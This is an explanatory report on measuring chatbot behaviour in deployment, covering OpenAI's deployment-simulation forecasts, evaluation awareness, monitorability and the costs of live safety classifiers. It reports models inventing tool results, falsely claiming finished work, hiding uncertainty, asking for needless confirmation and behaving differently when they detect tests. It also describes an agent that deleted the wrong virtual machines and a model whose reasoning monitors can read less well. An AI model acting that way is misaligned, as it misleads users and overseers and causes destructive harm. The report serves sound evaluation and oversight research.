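Human labelling of live traffic also requires someone to read private conversations, some of them with people in crisis. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes a detector meant to avoid this. It looks only at the model's answers and doesn't try to judge whether the user has come to harm. It searches for eight behaviours that could contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions, encouraging the user to replace human relationships, or promising always to agree.

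The researchers generated 47,062 answers by giving three models prompts designed to provoke these behaviours. GPT-5.4.2 labelled most of them, and one person checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4 per cent. In the best detector, a lightweight statistical classifier picks out suspicious answers and a language model then checks only those. On held-out answers with human labels, the detector had a recall of 0.76, and 86 per cent of its flags were correct.

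The team then ran its detectors on conversations that other researchers had already collected, including 10,066 ChatGPT answers from WildChat. The first stage cut calls to the language model by about 97 per cent. But the share of answers flagged for at least one behaviour ranged from 0.4 per cent for the language model alone to 3.8 per cent for one of the classifiers. The two-stage detector flagged 1.5 per cent, more than the language model alone, even though it should flag an answer only when the language model agrees. Nobody labelled a representative sample of these answers, so the true prevalence is unknown.

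Akpinar and colleagues recommend validating a detector on synthetic and public conversations before deployment, so that staff don't routinely have to read users' chats. They warn that the detector's calibration, meaning how well its scores match actual probabilities, may not carry over to live traffic.

One reason is the base rate. Suppose a fifth of the test answers show a behaviour, and a detector identifies them with a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.86. The detector then wrongly flags about 3 per cent of the other answers. If only one in 1,000 live answers shows the behaviour and the error rates stay the same, about 2 per cent of the flags will be correct, compared with 86 per cent in the test.

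The error rates can also change because real conversations differ from the synthetic ones. On WildChat, the two-stage detector flagged at most 0.2 per cent of answers for any one behaviour, so its false positive rate there must have been far below 3 per cent. On conversations from Replika, a companion chatbot, the language model flagged 26.7 per cent of answers for claiming a physical body. Many of these answers contained role-play directions like those a user might write between asterisks, which the researchers had left out of the training data. An operator that never looks at its own traffic wouldn't know which case applied to it. To produce a credible prevalence figure, it would still need people to check a small sample, perhaps from users who have agreed to it.

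### Can a company measure its own bias?

OpenAI defined political bias according to its own Model Spec, wrote the ideal answers, used another of its models as the grader and chose which results to publish. It also had an interest in reporting little bias. Fortune (2025) describes the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI" as the background to Anthropic's test, which came out a month after OpenAI's.

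In OpenAI's defence, outsiders have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so without the company's own measurements there would probably be no production estimate. OpenAI published its five criteria, some example questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, so others can criticise its definition of political slant. It also published unflattering figures on distress, though it put the 65 to 80 per cent improvement first.

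This defence explains why OpenAI ran the measurement, but not why it withheld the sample size, the cut-off and the grader's error rate. None of these would reveal anything about a user. OpenAI could also let outsiders write the criteria or supply the labelled cases while its own staff run the analysis. Anthropic later did something similar with outside researchers' questions about Claude's traffic.

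Outsiders can at least test the models, and their results are less favourable. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 89 per cent for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, behind two Claude models at 95, Grok 4 at 96 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, although the two highest scores on its test went to models from Google and xAI.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people instead. They define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views, and about equally from each. By that standard, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, but Grok's did not. Like OpenAI, they found that charged questions were harder to answer well. In another study, by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, users overwhelmingly perceived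 a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

These findings don't refute the 0.01 per cent figure. An answer can cover both sides, and so pass OpenAI's test, while liberals still like it more than conservatives do. The studies also used chosen questions instead of everyday traffic. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) raises a different objection, that average scores can hide unequal treatment. It varied users' stated political identity and found that two systems could look equally centrist even though one answered some groups and refused others. OpenAI's test varied the slant of the questions instead, so it might not reveal this difference.

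No outside group appears to have replicated either of OpenAI's production estimates. The company's main later update on distress, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), gives no new prevalence figures. It reports better results on internal tests, including a 50 per cent improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also explains that some signs of danger emerge only when several conversations are read together. A count of individual messages, like the one from October 2025, would miss those cases however accurate the grader was.

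## Deployment simulation: OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour before release

OpenAI's figures on political bias and distress were for models already in public use. In 2026 the company published a method, deployment simulation, for estimating such figures before release. Its researchers take real conversations with the current model, have the next model write a new answer in each, and count how often the new answers show a given fault. Unlike in Petri, the messages come from real users, but no user sees the new answers.

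### Five steps

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Marcus Williams, Hannah Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the procedure for a candidate model X that will replace a deployed model Y.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest.
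2. X writes the next answer to each prefix, in a setting as close to the live product as they can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic from X and compare the results with the forecast.

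In the paper's notation, X→Y is a simulation in which model X answers prefixes from model Y's traffic. For a given behaviour, r(X→Y) is the share of simulated answers that the grader flags, and r(X) is the share it flags once X is live. The forecast is that r(X) will equal r(X→Y). For example, when GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's prefixes, the rate of hateful content was 25.1 per 100,000 answers. The live rate rose from 17.9 for GPT-5.2 to 39.0 for GPT-5.4, so the forecast correctly predicted an increase but was too low.

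Freezing the graders prevents a change in their instructions from being mistaken for a change in the model. But it doesn't correct their errors, so a forecast can match the live rate while both are too high.

The simulation covers one answer per conversation, because preliminary tests with more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. This makes the audit in step 3 harder, because the conversation ends before the user can react. In live traffic, a user's reaction can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for, and *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used such reactions to find faults.

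### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive deployments, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before answering. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and leaves out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

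The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, extremism, or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot emotionally. Most of the other nine concern honesty, including presenting uncertain information as certain and claiming to have finished work the model has not done. Neither sycophancy nor political slant is on the list. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the method can estimate any property of a deployed model, so adding them would take a grader for each. Before releasing the April 2025 update, OpenAI could have used a sycophancy grader to compare it with its predecessor on the same real messages.

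A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than what the company could have predicted without it, so the researchers compared theirs with two baselines. The first was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved and covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories. The second was the assumption that each misbehaviour rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

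The simulation was better than the older test, Challenging Prompts, at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among changes of at least 1.5 times, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the older test in 7. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremism, where it predicted no change because models had made no errors on it. Without extremism, the simulation would have been right in 9 of 10 cases and the older test in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

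The 13 cases span three model changes. Only four concern GPT-5.4, and nine were retrospective. A forum post announcing *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents the 92 per cent as a result of the GPT-5.4 study, which makes it sound like a record of advance predictions.

The simulation also estimates the rates themselves, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table gives the forecasts for some behaviours that relate to values, in cases per 100,000 answers.

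| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The first row shows the method's best result. False statements about tools more than tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5 per cent. The last row shows a serious error, because the simulation forecast a slight decrease in a behaviour that became two and a half times as common.

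### The hypothesis that failed

The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the result they later observed, with K flagged answers out of N:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had the lower, and therefore better, score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the previous model's rates, so the hypothesis failed. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and that the simulation has a built-in bias, which reduces accuracy most when there is little change to detect.

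This is a fair account of the result, but it gives limited reassurance to someone deciding on a release, because they can't know beforehand which rates will change. If the simulation forecasts a rise, they have to judge whether the rise is real or the usual bias.

The formula gives common behaviours the most weight, so a few honesty categories largely decided the outcome. The forecast for false facts, in the table's fourth row, worsened the simulation's result by more than its entire deficit. That category is also one of the less reliable to grade. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false flags in this category. A better grader might therefore have changed the verdict, in either direction.

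The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors. One, a mistyped rate for false facts, had favoured the simulation, and the other had weakened the older test.

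In the corrected analysis, the simulation beats Challenging Prompts by a margin that would arise by chance about one time in 20, and the researchers caution against treating this as confirmation. The 6 March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either rival. The researchers published all three versions, so outsiders can see how much the result depends on the corrections.

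### The 21-fold miss

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, but the rate more than tripled.

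To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, r(5.4→5.4), in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. Any gap between r(5.4→5.4) and the live rate r(5.4) must come from the simulated environment, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same. The gap between r(5.4→5.2) and r(5.4→5.4) comes only from the difference in prefixes. Most of the large errors, including this one, came from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

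The researchers suspect the error arose mainly because the software that produced the answers differed from the software behind the live product. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, the problem was in the engineering, which is easier to fix than a change in how people use a new model. But nobody could have told from the forecast, before release, how large the error was.

Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit in step 3 works. A retrospective test on a simulation of GPT-5.1 showed that the audit would have revealed this new fault before the model's release. Because this is a single, fairly common behaviour, it is weak evidence that the audit can find others.

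### Tests that look like tests

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. This detection, called evaluation awareness, is a problem for any laboratory measurement of values. OpenAI, in joint work with the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classify each as ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI gives a figure of 5.1 per cent for simulated conversations. The tests were recognisable by their exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name like "solution.py". The real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying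 out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

This shows only that a model can recognise the tests when asked. To find out whether it does so unprompted, the researchers had another model read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. GPT-5.2 stated that it was in such a test in 1.2 per cent of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8 per cent in the other, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it in 62 and 76 per cent of runs, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

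The traditional tests in this comparison covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating on tasks. They did not include Challenging Prompts or a values questionnaire. A questionnaire would probably look at least as much like a test as these did, but OpenAI notes that tests built from real conversations largely avoid this problem.

Realistic prefixes don't remove every cue that a model might be in a test. One explanation, given in a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models mention being in a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real and simulated use. A natural-looking conversation also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The simulation looked real to the model, but the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21.

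### What a sample of a million can miss

A simulation can find only what turns up in its sample, and a simple rule gives the limit. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of answers and a researcher checks n of them at random. Each answer is free of the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible after zero cases, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

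(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a researcher finds no cases in 100,000 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. A behaviour with that rate has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. The rule assumes that the answers are independent and that the grader catches every case.

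Williams and colleagues also use a threshold of about 0.003 per cent for their claim that GPT-5.4 brought no new kind of misalignment to ChatGPT, but they derived it more strictly. Their sample had about 700,000 conversations, for which the rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004 per cent. However, they assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286 per cent would appear about 20 times on average and would have a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5 per cent. The audit found nothing new, so the researchers could rule out new misalignment more common than about one answer in 35,000, if their assumption about the audit holds.

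Deployment simulation is likely to miss rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of including one. For a 95 per cent chance, the company would have to regenerate and grade 30 million answers. Yet a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would fail in this way about ten times daily.

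The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as Pinterest does when it measures rule-breaking content. OpenAI has since described LASER, a tool that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick the conversations most worth testing. Heavier sampling would not help find a failure that only a new feature can provoke, because no old conversation would contain the trigger.

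### Rates that move between releases

Williams and colleagues also tracked the live rates week by week. For the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's lifetime than between that model and the next. The pattern reversed for the quarter of categories that varied most, so the largest changes came with new models.

Shifts in what users ask may not explain all of the weekly variation. OpenAI also changes the system prompt and other settings during a deployment, and the analysis could not separate the two effects. Chance also contributes. The sample for GPT-5.2 had about 200,000 conversations over seven and a half weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. If the weekly figures come from that sample, a behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations would appear once or twice a week, and its measured rate could easily double without any real change.

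OpenAI learned to take prefixes from the most recent traffic instead of a long historical period. The finding is also a reason for auditors to test more than once per release, whichever cause dominates. If users drive the variation, a test covers only the people using the model at the time. If the company's own adjustments drive it, the product has changed without a new model name to prompt another test.

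An operator could tell whether a change in behaviour came from its own adjustments or from its users by running the same fixed set of prefixes on the live system every week. A change in those results would point to the adjustments, while a change that appeared only in fresh traffic would point to the users. Weekly runs would cost more than a single test, but the operator would already have the prefixes and graders.

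### Tools and the outside world

Simulation is hardest when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects what it does next. OpenAI usually can't restore the outside world to its state during the original conversation. It also can't let an untested model act on live systems, because the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict.

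Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To test realism, they gave a GPT-5.4 model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had it pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time when the tool simulator had no help. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to some services. The error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

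A judge may do no better than guessing because it is a poor judge. Better evidence comes from having GPT-5.4 repeat its own past tasks, which produced rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real use. However, all of this relied on records of employees' code that OpenAI already had. It would have no such records for many outside customers, whose files and accounts are on other companies' machines.

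*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a less ambitious use of simulation at Nubank, a digital bank, which tests its customer-service agents this way before customers use them. The simulation invents replies for any tool that would change an account, so it doesn't test how the real systems behind those tools behave. It can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and it has caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses it to choose which changes to try with real customers, then decides whether to deploy them based on the results of those live trials.

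### A version for outsiders

Outsiders can't use private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tested WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to publication in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last answer in each. The resulting rates of misbehaviour differed from those in deployment by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models behaved better in 63.9 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

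This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. It lets an outsider distinguish a behaviour that affects one answer in 300 from one that affects one in 30,000, but it is much too coarse to show that a behaviour has become 50% more common since the last release.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misalignment. Without it, the mean error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) included more models and found a rise from 3.6 times to 4.0 times. The effect was greatest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can't detect a model's doubts from a confident answer alone.

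WildChat is weakest on the behaviours most relevant to honesty. For six categories connected with longer tasks and tools, including false facts, invented tool results and concealed uncertainty, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, and a few extreme ratios may explain it. Larger errors in these six categories are still plausible, because two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting.

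Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which private logs do not. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri tests for deception and other serious misconduct in invented scenarios, while WildChat consists of everyday chat. The two researchers suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as how well a model handles refusals and uncertainty. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, gave almost the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model.

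These tests probably overstate how well an outsider could do, because the researchers ran the models through OpenAI's own safety systems, as in the live product, and someone using the API might get different answers. An outsider could complete only the first four steps, since the fifth requires live traffic. No outside group appears to have replicated the forecasts.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI included early versions of the method in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, OpenAI called the procedure "still experimental" and warned of significant biases, evident from the differences between simulated and real rates for GPT-5.4. The results for GPT-5.5 were mixed. In *GPT 5.5*, a newsletter review of the card, thezvi read the comparison between the two models' simulated rates as roughly "a wash".

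OpenAI made this method of comparison standard in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. The company simulated both GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and GPT-5.5 on the same traffic, instead of comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's live rate. Any bias that affects both simulations equally then cancels out. To check the simulation, OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its live rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment.

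In the card, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of answers, and that poor responses on mental health and false claims of completed work would fall. OpenAI called a change significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 10 per cent of the time. It did not adjust for testing many categories at once, so about one in ten categories with no real change would be called significant. OpenAI judged the rise in sexual content acceptable because the absolute rate was low and the model met the company's "safety bar", but the card doesn't give the rate that would have failed.

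The card also shows how easily the fifth step can be skipped. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since April that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. Until it does, the study of GPT-5.4 is the only one that lets outsiders compare registered forecasts with live results, and improvements to the method between releases keep it from building up a track record.

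Staff use at OpenAI provides at least a partial check on the forecasts for coding agents. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff began using the model. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them.

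Some failures develop over a longer period than the simulation covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built for long-running tasks failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. OpenAI also says that a useful evaluation should match the length of real tasks as well as their variety. Regenerating one turn at a time may not meet that standard.

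In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks that OpenAI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less monitorable than Sol, meaning that an observer could infer its behaviour less well from its reasoning. If the monitor that flags misbehaviour still relies largely on that reasoning, as it did for Sol, some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour the monitor missed.

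## Safety classifiers that run live: cost and delay

Companies check some answers while a model is still writing them. They use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe, to look for content they forbid, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published figures on what these checks cost and how often they are wrong. The figures give some idea of what it would take to check a model's values in the same way.

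### OpenAI's fast classifiers and slow reasoner

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two kinds of classifier. The traditional kind is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and it learns to reproduce those labels. It runs quickly and cheaply, but it isn't given the rules the labellers followed, so the company has to retrain it whenever the rules change. gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, takes a written policy along with the text, reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy.

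The pair is an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses on its own products. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to flag any content that might be relevant. It sets them to miss as little as possible, even if they also flag a lot of harmless text. Safety Reasoner then judges the flagged content against a detailed set of categories, which helps determine how the system should respond. For example, the classifiers might send it a question about how viruses spread but not one about baking bread, and it would allow an ordinary textbook answer to the virus question.

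Even with this sorting, the reasoner uses a lot of compute. OpenAI says safety reasoning took as much as 16 per cent of total compute in some recent launches, but gives no average. The company often applies stricter policies and more compute to a new model, then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks in practice.

OpenAI also says the method can take too much time and computing to use on all of a platform's content. In some cases it therefore runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user gets the answer without waiting for the verdict, and OpenAI can still intervene afterwards. For image generation and Sora 2, its video generator, Safety Reasoner runs in real time and blocks unsafe output as it is generated. The extra delay probably matters less there because people already expect to wait for a video.

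OpenAI doesn't publish response times for Safety Reasoner. It recommends its open models when accurate labels with an explanation matter more than speed. The larger one, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, fits on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. On that model's download page, OpenAI suggests the smaller one to developers who need faster verdicts.

Slower reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it applied all of them correctly to a text. The open models succeeded on 46.3 and 43.6 per cent of texts, and Safety Reasoner on 52.2 per cent. This is a strict test. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but if there were ten, a model that applied each one correctly 93 per cent of the time, with independent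 errors, would get all ten right on only 48 per cent of texts. OpenAI also says that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these reasoning models.

### Overheads and false alarms elsewhere

Anthropic's classifiers are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the cost of the first version from the number of tokens its classifiers would read and write on 1,000 real Claude.ai exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic said when it introduced the system that the increase in refusals on live traffic was not statistically significant.

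An extra 23.7 per cent is 19 per cent of the new total, slightly more than OpenAI's maximum of 16 per cent. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't say exactly what its total includes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this cost. Anthropic first tried a classifier that reads each answer together with the user's prompt, which was more reliable but cost 50 per cent more than the old system. It then put a smaller classifier in front, which cost about a third as much to run and passed on roughly 10 per cent of traffic to the larger one. Because the smaller classifier read everything, it accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining cost.

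Anthropic therefore replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no extra computation. In one example from the paper, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The finished system adds roughly 1 per cent to computing costs.

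Anthropic ran the two-stage classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system normally scores live traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Because the second stage cleared about 99 per cent of what the probe passed on, the probe does not need to be precise.

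Anthropic describes the change from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless queries. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the old design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of production queries. The new system refuses about a third fewer than that, so much of the 87 per cent may come from changes such as stricter thresholds. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, in which case the false alarm rate is below 0.05 per cent.

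Google DeepMind has tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn that using a second, equally capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of running a chatbot. Their chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, doing the same job. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.3 per cent for Flash. It did better on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, wrongly flagging 6.7 per cent of them, compared with 14.1 per cent for Flash.

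Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for doubtful ones produced fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the margins of error are wide, and the results come from test sets. Google DeepMind says the work informed the probes it now uses in Gemini, but the paper gives no false alarm rate for live traffic.

| System | What it looks for | Reported cost | False alarms or refusals |
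|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Reasoner | Several kinds of forbidden content | Up to 16% of total compute | No rate given |
| Anthropic, first version | Help with weapons of mass destruction | 23.7% extra compute | 0.38 points more refusals of harmless queries |
| Anthropic, newer version | Help with weapons of mass destruction | About 1% extra compute | 0.05% of live queries flagged |
| Google DeepMind, probe alone | Help with cyberattacks | Under 1/10,000 of a language model's cost | 0.7% of ordinary short test prompts |

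### The price of grading values

None of these systems measures a model's values in general. Suppose an operator wants to do that for a chatbot with a million conversations a day, each 3,000 tokens long. It has 20 graders, one for each value, and every grader reads every conversation:

1,000,000 × 3,000 × 20 = 60 billion input tokens a day

At $2 per million tokens, grading every conversation costs $120,000 a day, or about $44 million a year. Grading a random 1 per cent costs $1,200 a day and still covers 10,000 conversations, which is enough to measure common behaviour but too few to measure very rare failures.

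These numbers are illustrative and leave out the graders' output, which can cost more than the text they read. Output tokens are usually more expensive than input tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, writing 200 tokens of reasoning for each verdict would add $40,000 a day to the cost of grading everything, and writing 1,000 tokens would add $200,000.

The calculation also assumes that each grader reads a finished conversation once. An inline check has to judge every answer before the user sees it, with the earlier conversation as context. If the 3,000 tokens consist of ten equal exchanges, a grader that starts from the beginning each time reads 300 tokens, then 600, and so on up to 3,000, for a total of 16,500. This 5.5-fold increase raises the daily bill to $660,000. Caching, which stores the results of earlier reading, can avoid much of the repetition. Cunningham and colleagues rely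 on it to check answers as the model writes them.

Waiting also reduces the cost of computing, because a chip is more efficient when it handles many requests at once. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) measured this for a small model on Nvidia's B300 chip. With sixteen users instead of one, the chip used about a third as much energy per token, but each user waited three times as long between tokens. An operator that scores stored conversations can accept the longer wait more easily than one that holds back an answer until the check has finished.

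An operator can save chips by letting work queue. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that uses language models to label social media posts and live video. It handles more than 300 million requests a day, and no user waits for the results. For one of its classifiers, 25 H100 chips could handle the average load over three months, but Meta would have needed at least 99 to label everything as it arrived, even in the busiest hour. Less urgent work can be late, however. In one month, only 69 to 83 per cent of items in the two lowest-priority groups met their deadlines.

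### What a research run costs

A research team pays for its test once. In one large example, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents under the same conditions, running nine models on nine benchmarks in areas including coding and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. Running them in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time needed from weeks to hours.

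*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports an updated total cost of about $46,000 for 242 runs, each testing one agent on one benchmark. The median cost of testing an agent on all eight of the paper's selected benchmarks was roughly $800, which a company could easily afford before every release.

Such totals may be less exact than they look. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found three errors in the leaderboard, and the leaderboard's maintainers reproduced and disclosed them. The paper also warns that if the software counts a model call twice, the resulting cost still looks plausible, so nobody may notice. This doesn't show that the $40,000 is wrong.

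The leaderboard tests whether agents complete tasks and provides little evidence about their values. But studies of values can be cheap too. Grading the 3.18 million answers that IssueBench collects from each model would cost about $3,200 at the price used above, if each answer has 500 tokens, plus the cost of producing the answers.

The $40,000 for the leaderboard would pay for grading every conversation in the example chatbot for eight hours, or 1 per cent of them for about a month. A research budget can therefore cover a sample for a while, but the operator has to keep paying for as long as it wants current results.

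### Why values fit an inline check badly

A classifier that looks for forbidden content can often act as soon as the content appears. Once an answer contains instructions for making a nerve agent, nothing later in it can make it acceptable. Anthropic's system works this way, and a single flag blocks everything that follows.

A classifier often can't judge the values in an answer until the answer is complete. An answer about abortion may set out one side's arguments in its first three paragraphs and the other side's in the next three. A check run halfway through would flag it as biased. A check run too early could also miss a fault such as flattery, which may lie in what the model leaves out. If a business plan has no source of income, nobody can tell whether the model will mention this until it has finished commenting on the plan.

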